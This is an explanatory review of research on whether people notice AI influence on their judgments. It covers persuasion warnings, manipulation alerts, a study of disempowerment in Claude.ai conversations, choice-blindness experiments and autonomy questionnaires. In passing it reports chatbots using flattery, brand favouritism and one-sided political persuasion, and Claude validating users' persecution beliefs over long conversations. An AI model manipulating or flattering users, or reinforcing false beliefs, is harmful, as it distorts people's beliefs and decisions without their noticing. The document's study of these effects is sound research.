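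The best evidence from real users is in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked with a chatbot that tried to change their political views, usually by arguing against their starting position. Before the conversation, some read a short warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning reduced the shift in their views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), but this percentage depends on the method of averaging. When the results were pooled in points on a 100-point scale, the warning reduced the shift by about 2 points. The average shift without a warning was 8.4 points, though that average is very uncertain.

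The warning reduced the chatbot's influence but did not significantly reduce people's ratings of their trust in generative AI, so a researcher who had measured only trust would have missed the benefit.

The warning was longer than Ibrahim and colleagues' banners, and it mentioned motives and manipulation. But it also dealt with a chatbot that argues against people, which already gives them a reason to resist before a warning adds another. People have little to resist when a chatbot agrees with them. The political subject matter probably doesn't explain the difference, because Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Marvel and Ju in which warnings did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions.

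More specific warnings don't always work better. In their second experiment, Orchinik and Rand told some people which position the chatbot would argue for, and found no significant difference from the general warning. In shopping experiments with 2,012 people, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that disclosure labels modelled on those of online shops did not seem enough to reveal a chatbot's sales tactics. Only 22.3% of the people whose chatbot was trying to persuade them reported any bias.

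The timing of a warning may matter more. The DISARM interface, which labelled manipulative messages as they arrived, greatly reduced a chatbot's effect on beliefs. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach with 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation. The chatbot used several manipulative tactics, including flattery and favouring certain brands. When an animated dog on the screen alerted people to a tactic as it happened, they followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% without alerts. Neither briefing people beforehand nor using alerts that required a written response significantly reduced the share they followed.

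The experiment had about 30 people per group, too few to show much about which type of alert is best. The results also give little reassurance about flattery. Across the whole experiment, people flagged only 4% of the flattering messages as manipulative, and they followed 77% of the recommendations that came with flattery, the highest rate for any tactic. They would have followed some of these recommendations anyway, but the experiment can't show how many because it had no comparison group with an honest chatbot.

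Only one alert design changed people's decisions, and it did not significantly increase how often they flagged manipulation or how aware of it they said they had been. Someone relying on those reports alone would have concluded that the design had failed.

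## Feedback ratings from real conversations

People who use commercial chatbots can rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and human feedback is central to training these systems. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined whether users approve of conversations that could undermine their judgment. All the conversations came from Claude.ai, the website for Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 to find out how common such conversations are. For the ratings, they used a separate set of 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025.

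### Potential and actual disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. People can be worse off by this definition without feeling it, as they can on some philosophers' accounts of autonomy.

A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, or what they did after closing the window. The researchers therefore mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation is of a kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. They compare it to a visit to the doctor. A patient depends on the doctor both for treatment and for an understanding of their own health, which creates the potential for disempowerment, but a good doctor acts in the patient's interest. The study has three categories:

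- Reality distortion potential: the AI could leave the user with false beliefs, for example by agreeing that clicking sounds from a television mean a neighbour is spying through it.
- Value judgment distortion potential: the user hands moral judgments to the AI, for example by regularly asking it whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values, for example by having the AI write their messages to a partner.

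The last two categories mainly describe what users ask for and don't require the AI's advice to be bad. Someone who keeps asking what to do about a divorce could fall into the third category even if the advice is sound and suits their values. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone is not in itself disempowering, so many of the conversations they flagged may have done no harm.

### How the researchers classified conversations

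Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as most coding help. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the remaining 110,233 conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe in each category. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from automated ratings and summaries instead of reading the conversations.

The researchers checked Opus against a person who labelled 50 conversations that users had shared as feedback. The labels covered the three categories and four risk factors, such as emotional attachment to the AI. Opus chose the same level as the person in 74% of the 350 comparisons and came within one level in 96%. The second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be more than one level out only when the right answer was "severe". Errors of one level also matter, because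 the analysis of ratings depends on separating moderate cases from mild ones.

The researchers deliberately included many severe cases in this test, so it can't be used to estimate how often Opus wrongly flags ordinary conversations. Opus flagged 13,172 conversations for moderate or severe action distortion potential. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless conversations that reached it, about 5,000 of the 13,172 would be mistakes. The first model also screened out about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe in at least one category. Sharma and colleagues therefore present their figures as a broad picture, not as precise estimates.

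### How common the potential is

Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Disempowerment potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates depend heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category. For software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations, the figure was less than 1%.

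Severe cases would be hard to study in laboratory experiments. If the 2,800 people recruited for the warning-label trial had behaved like ordinary Claude users, only about two of their conversations would have had severe reality distortion potential. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe cases also tend to involve long conversations. In one group, Claude validated users' claims of persecution over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, whereas participants in the flattery experiments had eight turns. Some users ended relationships or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them. Researchers could not ethically set out to cause such outcomes.

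### What users approved of

Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of all rated interactions. The rate was higher for interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential in all three categories. The researchers found the same pattern across subjects, so a tendency to rate personal advice more generously than faulty code doesn't fully explain it. However, they combined moderate and severe cases, so the comparison doesn't show whether users approve of severe cases more often than moderate ones.

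Sharma and colleagues reason that users would have rated these interactions lower if they had noticed the disempowerment potential and disliked it. This inference is fair and matches the experiments in which people preferred flattering chatbots.

It is harder to say that users liked the conversations because of their disempowerment potential. Opus's instructions for rating reality distortion include considering whether the user pushed back, and describe severe cases as ones in which the user rarely did. People who argue with a chatbot are probably also less likely to give it a thumbs-up. Flagging conversations partly because the user didn't object would therefore tend to select satisfied users, even if they didn't care whether the AI was distorting reality.

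Timing may also contribute. Approval of all interactions rose from about 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, while disempowerment potential also became more common. The flagged interactions therefore came disproportionately from months in which users gave higher ratings overall. If flagged interactions were twice as common from May 2025 onwards as before, this effect alone would put their approval about one point above the overall average. The effect could not exceed four points, and comparing interactions from the same month would remove it.

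The people who leave ratings are also unusual. About 22% of a sample of rated conversations passed the initial screening, compared with 7% of ordinary conversations, so people seem more inclined to rate conversations that touch on personal matters. Clicking either rating button also sends the conversation to Anthropic, so someone uneasy about having asked a chatbot whether to leave their husband might close the window without leaving a rating, and their unease would be missing from the data.

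### When users expressed regret

For conversations with moderate or severe potential, the researchers also looked for signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief or acted against their own values. They call this actualized disempowerment. In the December sample, they found signs of actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and of actualized action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). They found no actualized value judgment distortion. These figures are probably underestimates, because people may never return to tell the chatbot what happened.

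In cases of action distortion, someone typically sent a message that Claude had drafted to a romantic interest, a former partner or a relative, and then came back upset. The summaries, which paraphrase users to protect their privacy, include remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most people who adopted false beliefs kept believing them.

The ratings differed accordingly:

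| Type of distortion | Approval when there was potential | Approval when there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgment | Above average | Well below average |
| Action | Above average | Well below average |

The low rating for value judgments deserves little weight. The researchers searched the feedback data for genuine examples to test the value-judgment classifier on and found none, so the cases it later flagged may be false positives.

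The result for actions is more believable but partly circular. The classifier uses expressions of regret as one of its signs, and someone who has just told Claude that they regret following its advice is unlikely to click thumbs-up. So the low approval doesn't independently confirm that these people had acted against their values. It does show that ratings can reflect regret that users have already felt by the time they rate.

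Most ratings probably come too early to capture later regret. A user might approve of a draft, send it and regret it a week later, but the data would include only the approval. Sharma and colleagues didn't follow individual users, so they can't say how often this happens. The users who gave a thumbs-up and those who expressed regret may have been different people, and many who gave a thumbs-up may still be glad they sent the message. Researchers would have to ask the same users again later to establish that people change their minds.

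Even sincere regret can be misleading, because many of these messages led to rejection or an argument, and people often regret their own decisions when they turn out badly. A remark like "it wasn't me" suggests more, because the person is complaining about the message and not only the reply. But they might also say it to avoid blame for a message that expressed exactly what they felt at the time.

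False beliefs create the opposite problem, because people who hold them usually don't know they are false. Users in these conversations said things like "you've opened my eyes", so it isn't surprising that they also gave positive ratings. Asking for ratings a week later would help only if something had changed their minds by then. Similarly, the classifier judged whether a belief was plausible from the conversation alone, and could not check whether, say, a user's colleagues really were plotting against them.

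### Wanting to be told what to do

Someone might click thumbs-up because an answer was correct, quick or comforting, without having considered whether their decision was still their own, so the rating is not a report of autonomy. Nobody randomly assigned these users to a more or less directive version of Claude, so there is also no measured influence to compare with their ratings. A later study of personal advice, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

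Users may also have good reasons to defer. According to Anthropic, people in the conversations with disempowerment potential actively asked Claude what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer, rather than being passively manipulated. Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings could reflect a robust desire to defer. A person who is exhausted or knows they panic about money may be acting on their own values when they ask someone else to decide.

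An example from another part of the study shows how hard it is to separate this from a loss of judgment. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw disempowering answers from a model, then tested which answers scored higher on a preference model, a program that scores answers during training based largely on what people have preferred. In one prompt, it is one in the afternoon, and a tired user who hasn't eaten and has a report due at five asks the AI to "just decide for me". One answer orders the user to eat and then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating first, but says the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds doable. The preference model scored the first answer much higher, and the researchers count that answer as supporting disempowerment.

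A hungry person with a deadline would understandably prefer the first answer too, and probably wouldn't lose any judgment by taking it. The same directness would matter more if the person were asking whether to end a marriage. Across all 360 prompts, choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering answers. Training on human preferences therefore needn't make a chatbot more disempowering, though in this test it didn't reliably make one less so either.

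## Psychological evidence on how well people know what influenced them

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists were debating how well people can explain their own choices. Many of their experiments are simpler than those on AI, because the researchers changed something small, such as the order of objects on a table, and asked people about it within minutes. People in some of these studies confidently defended choices they had never made, while people in others described quite accurately how much weight they had given each consideration.

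### Stockings and detergents

The best-known sceptical paper is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of its studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. Almost four times as many people chose the pair on the far right as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers raised it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

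Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs. For example, a finer knit is a more plausible reason to prefer a stocking than its position on a table. According to Nisbett and Wilson, this reasoning feels like introspection because people mistake the private things they do know, such as what they were paying attention to and how they feel about the result, for knowledge of how they made the choice.

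People also reported influences that had no detectable effect, as they would if they were relying on plausible theories. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Similarly, 55% of people who watched a film while a power saw ran outside said the noise had lowered their ratings, although it had no detectable effect.

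Another study counted both kinds of error. Before naming a detergent, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to say "Tide". Eight such cues doubled the share of intended answers on average, from 10% to 20%. For each cue, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of people who reported an influence by the estimated number who had been influenced. The results ranged from 0 to 244%, and at 244%, at least 144 of every 244 reports must have been false.

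Some participants in the study may also have been right to deny that the cue influenced them. If a cue doubled the number of intended answers without deterring anyone from giving them, half of the people who said "Tide" would have said it anyway. One of them might correctly explain that they said it because their mother uses it.

Nisbett and a colleague tested whether people know more about themselves than an outsider could guess. They had women read a job application and varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who hadn't seen the application, guessed how such details would affect their own judgments. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects. For liking, the correlation was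 −0.31, and for sympathy and flexibility it was close to zero. The outsiders did about as well as the readers on each rating, so even the accurate reports could have come from common knowledge about what makes someone seem intelligent.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each correlation seems to rest on only five pairs of averages, one for each detail, so the low correlations are very imprecise. Averages also don't show how well any one reader knew what had influenced her. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the results can't show how often people are wrong in everyday life. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson accepted in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

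They also describe an older experiment that closely parallels the AI studies of opinion change. In 1973, Goethals and Reckman reported on high-school students who had given their views on busing, which meant transporting children to other schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, a student working with the researchers argued against each group's shared view. Most supporters of busing came to oppose it. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned that they would check the answers. On average, the former supporters remembered having opposed busing all along, which gave them no reason to wonder what had changed their view. No student said that the discussion had changed their position.

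### Defending choices they had not made

*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* describes forcing, a technique in which a stage magician steers someone to a particular option and the person still reports having chosen freely. Psychologists have borrowed a different magic trick to test what people say about their choices.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph the person had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% when swaps they reported in later interviews were included. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

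Some people defended the swapped choice by citing a feature that only the new face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the person in the new photograph looked solemn. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as those for choices people had actually made.

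A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the stated reasons produced the choice. It doesn't follow that people usually invent their reasons. Johansson and colleagues raise that possibility, but their method can detect an invented reason only when the photographs have been swapped. The people who mentioned the smile hadn't noticed the swap, but they were still right about what they had liked.

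*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested whether people keep track of their moral opinions. In a park, 160 people rated their agreement with moral statements from 1 to 9. As they turned the pages, a lightly glued strip of paper came away and revealed reversed versions of some statements, while the ratings stayed the same. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden from monitoring email on a large scale now appeared to agree that such monitoring should be permitted. The researchers then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them.

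Participants noticed 41% of the reversals immediately, about three times the rate for faces, and about 47% in total. But 69% of them missed at least one of their two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Three raters read transcripts of these arguments without knowing the ratings and estimated how strongly each speaker agreed with the statement. Their estimates correlated 0.71 with the altered position for reversed statements that participants had accepted, and 0.59 with the real position for unaltered statements.

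People with more extreme ratings were more likely to notice the reversals, but they still missed 31% of them when they had chosen 1 or 9. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing than the rest. Similarly, philosophers who claimed a stable opinion on the trolley problem were still affected by the order of the cases.

It was reasonable for these participants to trust what appeared to be their own answer, marked in their own hand a few minutes earlier. Many people can also see good arguments on both sides of questions such as surveillance, and Hall and colleagues suggest that accepting a reversal may partly reflect openness to other views. But a participant who argued for email surveillance because of a strip of paper could not have given the real cause of their new position.

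### When the swapped choices are AI responses

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried a similar trick on people comparing AI responses, a task whose results developers use to train chatbots. Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each to choose the better response in 20 pairs. Participants sometimes had to explain their choice. For four of the pairs, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." The response they had chosen was no longer visible.

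Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people reported none of their four. One participant chose an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to link Lucifer with the morning star. The page then showed a different answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

Other explanations matched the response the person had originally chosen. Wu sees these as a sign of implicit memory, meaning that some trace of the original choice survived even though the person hadn't noticed the swap. A more ordinary possibility is that these people remembered why they had made their choice and wrote that down without rereading the page. In that case, they would have reported their reasons accurately despite missing the swap.

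In all, 20 participants (40%) showed some awareness of the swaps. Eleven caught at least one at the time, and the other nine described the manipulation only in a questionnaire at the end. Wu concludes that people can be aware of a manipulation without resisting it. But the page had asked participants why the response was better, not whether they had chosen it, and Wu counted a swap as detected only if the explanation explicitly said it was the wrong response. Participants who noticed a swap might have said nothing because they assumed they had clicked the wrong button, or because they wanted to carry on and get paid. Others may have worked it out only when the questionnaire made them think back. The results don't show which happened.

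Many of the choices may also have been close. Participants agreed with the preferences already recorded for these pairs only 56% of the time, and chance would give 50%. People have little reason to remember a choice they barely cared about. But Johansson and colleagues found that people missed swaps between dissimilar faces as often as swaps between similar ones, so close choices may not explain much. The 91% figure is good evidence that people seldom object without prompting, but probably fewer than 91% failed to notice.

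### A fair test of awareness

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that psychologists have accepted claims of unconscious influence too readily. In the research areas they review, they find little convincing evidence of it, largely because researchers measured awareness badly. They set out four criteria for a good measure of awareness. The table applies these to a typical item from the AI studies, the 2023 statement that the writing assistant "inspired or changed my thinking and argument".

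| Criterion | What a good measure does | How the 2023 item compares |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Gives answers that don't depend on irrelevant pressures, such as wanting to look good | Some people may not want to admit that software changed their mind |
| Relevance | Asks only about the information that affected the behaviour | It combines thinking with argument, while the experiment measured opinions and text separately |
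| Immediacy | Asks during the task or as soon as possible afterwards | People answered after they had finished writing, not as each suggestion appeared |
| Sensitivity | Gives people the same cues that they had when they acted | It offers no reminder of the suggestions |

By these standards the item is weak. A writer might have known that a suggestion about loneliness was persuasive, then forgotten it or taken the question to mean something else. Such a person's disagreement with the statement wouldn't show that the influence was unconscious, but the item's weakness at detecting awareness doesn't show that people were aware of the influence either.

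How demanding the test should be depends on its purpose. Johansson and colleagues accept that they would have found more detection if they had asked about it directly each time, and they expect that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if told to look for them. But they wanted to know what people notice when nothing has made them suspicious. Researchers need the most searching questions available to prove that an influence was unconscious, but to learn whether ordinary users will notice a slanted assistant, they need conditions like those of ordinary use.

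### Reasons and where they came from

Newell and Shanks's second objection to the stocking study is that shoppers may have correctly reported how they chose. Shoppers usually examined the stockings from left to right. They may have compared each pair with the one before and preferred the newer one whenever it seemed no worse. Because the pairs were identical, this rule would lead them to the last one. They would have chosen by judging quality, as they said, and position would have mattered only because it decided the order in which they looked. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views a flat each day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last. It would be odd to say that Thursday had unconsciously influenced the choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study misidentify what introspection is supposed to reveal.

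This defence works better for the shoppers' reasoning than for their conclusion. They may have described their reasoning correctly, but they believed that one of four identical pairs was better and didn't know that they would have chosen a different pair if the order had been different.

Newell and Shanks distinguish between the thoughts that lead directly to a decision and the earlier events that put those thoughts there. Someone who orders spinach because they believe it is healthy knows why they ordered it, even if they have forgotten that their mother told them so. The distinction also applies to AI. A person who says that social media is good because it connects distant friends may be giving their actual reason, even if an assistant suggested it ten minutes earlier and would have suggested a different one under other instructions. In that case, they would answer honestly and accurately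 when asked for their reasons, without mentioning the assistant.

The AI experiments measure the influence of the earlier event that gave users a reason for their judgment. Users who cannot identify that event don't know where the reason came from or what they would have thought without it, but they may still know what their reasons are.

### Evidence that people can describe their choices

The strongest evidence that people can know what influenced them comes from decisions in which they weigh several pieces of information. Researchers can use a long series of choices to estimate how much weight a person gave each piece, then compare those estimates with the weights the person reports.

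Early studies suggested that people have limited insight into what influences their judgments. In 1972, Slovic and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.34 between the weights that 13 stockbrokers said they used and the weights implied by their decisions. Newell and Shanks think that the way researchers asked the question partly explains such results. In many of these studies, researchers asked once, after as many as several hundred judgments, how "important" each factor was. People could take this to mean its importance in the world or in their own decisions.

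People reported what influenced them more accurately when researchers asked better questions. Lagnado and colleagues asked people after every prediction how much they had relied on each cue, and the answers agreed well with the predictions. Being asked so often didn't change how accurately people performed the task. Harries and colleagues had doctors decide whether to prescribe drugs to 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 charts showing how different doctors had weighed the patients' details and picked the three most like their own approach. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This result is hard to reconcile with Nisbett and Wilson's account, because knowing what doctors in general are taught wouldn't help a doctor tell their own chart from a colleague's.

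More recent work found similar results for everyday choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several ways, such as rental homes with different prices and sizes. They used computational models to infer how each person had chosen. The average correlation between the weights people said they gave each attribute and the weights inferred from their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly identified their whole method, including which shortcuts they had used. That is two to three times as many as would be expected from guessing. A group of decision scientists had expected people to know much less about their weights.

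These participants were far from perfect, and people may do worse when the decision is harder. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* compared what parents said mattered to them in a school with the schools they picked in a series of choice tasks. In about 16% of 2,828 choices, parents' stated weights would have led to a different school than the weights inferred from their choices. The correlation between rated importance and inferred weight, averaged over the seven school features, was only 0.39. The paper calculated each correlation across parents for a single feature, whereas Morris and colleagues calculated theirs across features for a single person, so the results aren't directly comparable.

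The studies show that people can often say which considerations they used, but not that they would recognise an AI's influence. Suppose a chatbot keeps mentioning commuting while someone is looking for a flat, and the person comes to care more about the journey to work. They could accurately say that the commute counted for more than the size of the kitchen, and still not know that it would have counted for less without the chatbot. Such reports would still help researchers find out what a chatbot had changed.

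### Influence on other people

People often expect a persuasive message to affect others more than it affects them, a pattern the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the third-person effect in 1983. In 2002, the psychologist Emily Pronin and colleagues described a related pattern, the bias blind spot, in which people see biases in other people's judgment more readily than in their own. Pronin argues that this is partly because people judge others by what they do, but judge themselves by looking inward for signs of bias, which they usually don't find.

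In the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Aronson told Nisbett and Wilson that when he explained to participants how an experiment was supposed to have affected them, they usually found the theory plausible. They thought that many others had probably reasoned that way, "but not they themselves". Similarly, participants in the trolley experiment were more likely to say that they would have made the same judgment without advice than to say this of others.

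This pattern doesn't prove that any particular person is mistaken. If advice changes a few people's judgments a lot and the rest not at all, most people can truthfully say that it influenced them less than average.

The face experiment offers a clearer case of overconfidence. Afterward, the researchers described a version in which someone secretly swapped the photographs and asked participants whether they would notice. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% said yes, though most of them had just missed three swaps. Unlike the people in the trolley experiment, they made a claim about themselves that the researchers could check directly.

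Asking people how much an AI system influences others would not solve the problem, because their answers would show what they believe about AI and other people. These beliefs may be no more accurate than the readers' belief that a description of a messy crib had made a sad story sadder.

### When reports should be accurate

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report the cause of a response accurately when the cause is easy to notice, is a plausible reason for the response, and few other plausible reasons could be confused with it. For example, someone hit by a stranger will dislike the stranger and know why. The later research suggests that accuracy also depends on the question people are asked.

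In the stock experiment, users could see the chatbot arguing for a ranking of companies, and their reports of influence rose along with its actual influence. Users of a writing assistant can see its suggestions but not the arguments it leaves out. Nisbett and Wilson thought people would be especially likely to overlook the influence of things that didn't happen, as when someone senses that an acquaintance dislikes them because the acquaintance made no friendly gestures. They also thought people expect large effects to have large causes, so a few grey words at the end of a sentence may seem too trivial to have changed anyone's mind about the death penalty.

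Reports should also be better when the question is immediate and specific. Someone who has just accepted a suggestion can probably say whether they had been about to write something else. Half an hour later, they would have to reconstruct it, and a general question about whether the assistant influenced them doesn't specify which moment to think about. Frequent questions did no harm in Lagnado and colleagues' prediction task, but they might make someone writing an essay more guarded, just as people became suspicious after noticing one swapped photograph.

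Finally, people are more likely to identify the real cause when they have no flattering alternative. Someone whose opinion changed while talking to a chatbot can say that they thought the matter through, which sounds better than saying that the chatbot persuaded them. Often both are true, so it is easy to mention only the first. People are less tempted to leave out the advice when taking it reflects well on them. For example, people who judged moving dots readily reported the influence of the algorithm that was always right.

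A self-report can meet all these conditions and still come from a general theory about what influences people. This does little harm if the theory fits the case, but popular theories about AI are changing quickly. If people come to expect chatbots to sway them, more people will probably report being influenced, whether or not they were.

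## Why perceived-autonomy questionnaires cannot validate an interface

Designers who want to show that an AI tool leaves its users in charge usually ask them to rate statements about control, ownership or agency after a task. If the ratings are high, or higher than for a rival design, the designers may conclude that the interface protects people's judgment. The ratings can show how people felt, but they can't show that the interface didn't influence their judgments, even if everyone answers honestly and the scale passes the usual statistical checks.

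### Reliable answers about a feeling

Qin and colleagues' essay-writing experiment used a typical scale. It combined "I had full control over the writing content" with items on whether the result matched the writer's plan and whether the AI felt like a helper in the person's own writing. The researchers averaged each person's answers and reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.819, which they called good.

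Cronbach's alpha is a measure of reliability. It is high when people who agree strongly with one item also tend to agree strongly with the others. If answers to each item vary by about the same amount,

α = k·c / (1 + (k − 1)·c),

where k is the number of items and c is the average correlation between them. With three items, an alpha of 0.819 implies an average correlation of about 0.60. Researchers can also raise alpha just by asking more questions of the same kind. Six items with the same average correlation would give 0.90.

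This formula does not include what the AI did. Even if the assistant had pushed every essay toward one side of the argument, alpha would still be 0.819 as long as people gave the same answers. A value of 0.819 is evidence that the questionnaire is reliable, but not that it measures the AI's influence.

A questionnaire's validity depends on the conclusion drawn from it. Qin and colleagues concluded that people felt less autonomous when the assistant used only passages they had highlighted, and the scale suits that conclusion. The average score was 4.39 out of 7 in this group and 5.38 in the group whose assistant used the full articles. To conclude that either assistant preserved people's independent judgment, the researchers would need evidence that autonomy scores fall when an assistant changes what people think, which Cronbach's alpha does not provide.

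Logs from the same experiment show that such feelings can be only loosely related to what happened. Unrevised AI-written words made up 92% of the final essays in the highlighting group and 71% in the other. The highlighting group reported less autonomy, so the scores reflected the difference between the groups. But participants in the other group still tended to agree that they had been in control, even though most of their text was unrevised AI writing.

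The two groups also gave the AI about the same credit on items such as "Overall, I feel AI contributed to the writing". These similar ratings could be accurate, because some of the items asked about ideas and structure, which an assistant can influence as much in a short passage as in a long one. With only 46 participants, the similarity could also be due to chance. Someone who asked only these questions would have missed a 21-percentage-point difference in how much of the text the AI had written.

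### Feeling in control without the AI, and with it

People can feel less in control when no AI is involved. In *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that helps people without legal training read Chinese court judgments. It adds a summary, a timeline, a map of the court's reasoning and an AI guide, with links to the original text. Sixteen people read one theft judgment with the tool and another as an ordinary PDF.

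With the tool, participants finished in 10.4 minutes on average instead of 14.7, and their ratings of their own understanding rose from 3.95 to 5.45 out of 7. Their comprehension test scores rose from 7.75 to 8.81 out of 10, but the confidence interval for this gain runs from −0.11 to 2.24, so it could be due to chance. Participants clearly felt that they understood more, but there were too few of them to tell from the test whether they did.

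Everyone then read a third judgment with a PDF and the chatbot DeepSeek, and rated all three ways of reading for perceived control. JudgmentLens averaged 6.19 out of 7 and DeepSeek with the PDF averaged 5.06. The PDF alone had the lowest average, 2.50, although it was the only option without an AI that could influence the reader.

Participants may have taken "control" to mean having a good grasp of the case. One complained of repeatedly having to "think through and organize" a lot of material when using the PDF. This participant was exercising independent judgment and found it hard work. Participants also gave their ratings in retrospect and always used DeepSeek last, but these weaknesses are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

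Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their questionnaire measured perceived control, not whether people detected errors or relied on the AI appropriately. They had also checked the AI's material by hand before the study, so participants had little opportunity to catch mistakes.

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an assistant that sometimes suggested text with planted spelling or grammatical errors. Some participants first watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the others watched a longer one that also explained how it generated suggestions. The researchers expected the fuller explanation to make people more careful.

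Instead, people who had seen it accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters contained more errors (d = 0.67). Chance alone would produce a difference in errors this large about one time in 40. The result for accepted suggestions is more tentative because it comes from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for multiple comparisons. The results of a pilot with eight people had also gone in the opposite direction.

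The two groups reported similarly high control and ownership. With about 24 people in each, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, but the interviews suggest why there may not have been one. People said they felt in control because they could ask for suggestions when they wanted, edit them and reject them. "I could reject all of them or I could choose an option," one said. Both groups had these options, so both could truthfully report control, whether or not they used the options well.

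If a donation form has a box ticked in advance, everyone can untick it, so everyone can accurately say that the choice was theirs. A randomised comparison might still find that more people donate when the box starts out ticked.

Some designers measure only users' feeling of autonomy, even when they are trying to prevent AI from influencing users' judgments. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind tool for making images, stories and videos. The tool is meant to reduce anchoring, in which a polished first draft from an AI narrows what people then consider. Before generating anything, it asks questions and shows its assumptions, which the user can edit.

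Wang and Pushkarna chose to measure people's sense of agency because, they write, it doesn't reliably track how much the person and the AI each contributed. For the same reason, the ratings can't show whether the tool reduced anchoring. Eight colleagues who tried the tool gave it average ratings of 4.09 for agency but 2.75 for authorship, on a scale where 3 meant it made no difference and 5 meant it strengthened the feeling. One said that after choosing between options at every step, they didn't know "if this was what I wanted in the first place". The AI had supplied those options, so they could have become anchors themselves. Wang and Pushkarna call the study exploratory and recommend a controlled comparison.

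### Claimed authorship and logged text

Researchers can check people's reports against computer logs. In *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), 302 people wrote a short argumentative essay with a chatbot's help. After each exchange, they rated how confident they were that they could complete the essay on their own. At the end, they rated how much they felt like the author and whether they had been in control of the writing.

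The researchers compared each essay with the text the chatbot had contributed. They counted shared three-word sequences to detect copying, and used a language model's numerical representations of the texts to detect similar meaning. They removed material the chatbot had repeated from the user.

In the main comparison, participants' self-reports matched the logs, so they reflected something real about how people used the AI. The 83 people whose confidence fell during the task had more of the chatbot's wording and ideas in their essays than the 171 whose confidence stayed steady. They also reported feeling less like authors and less in control.

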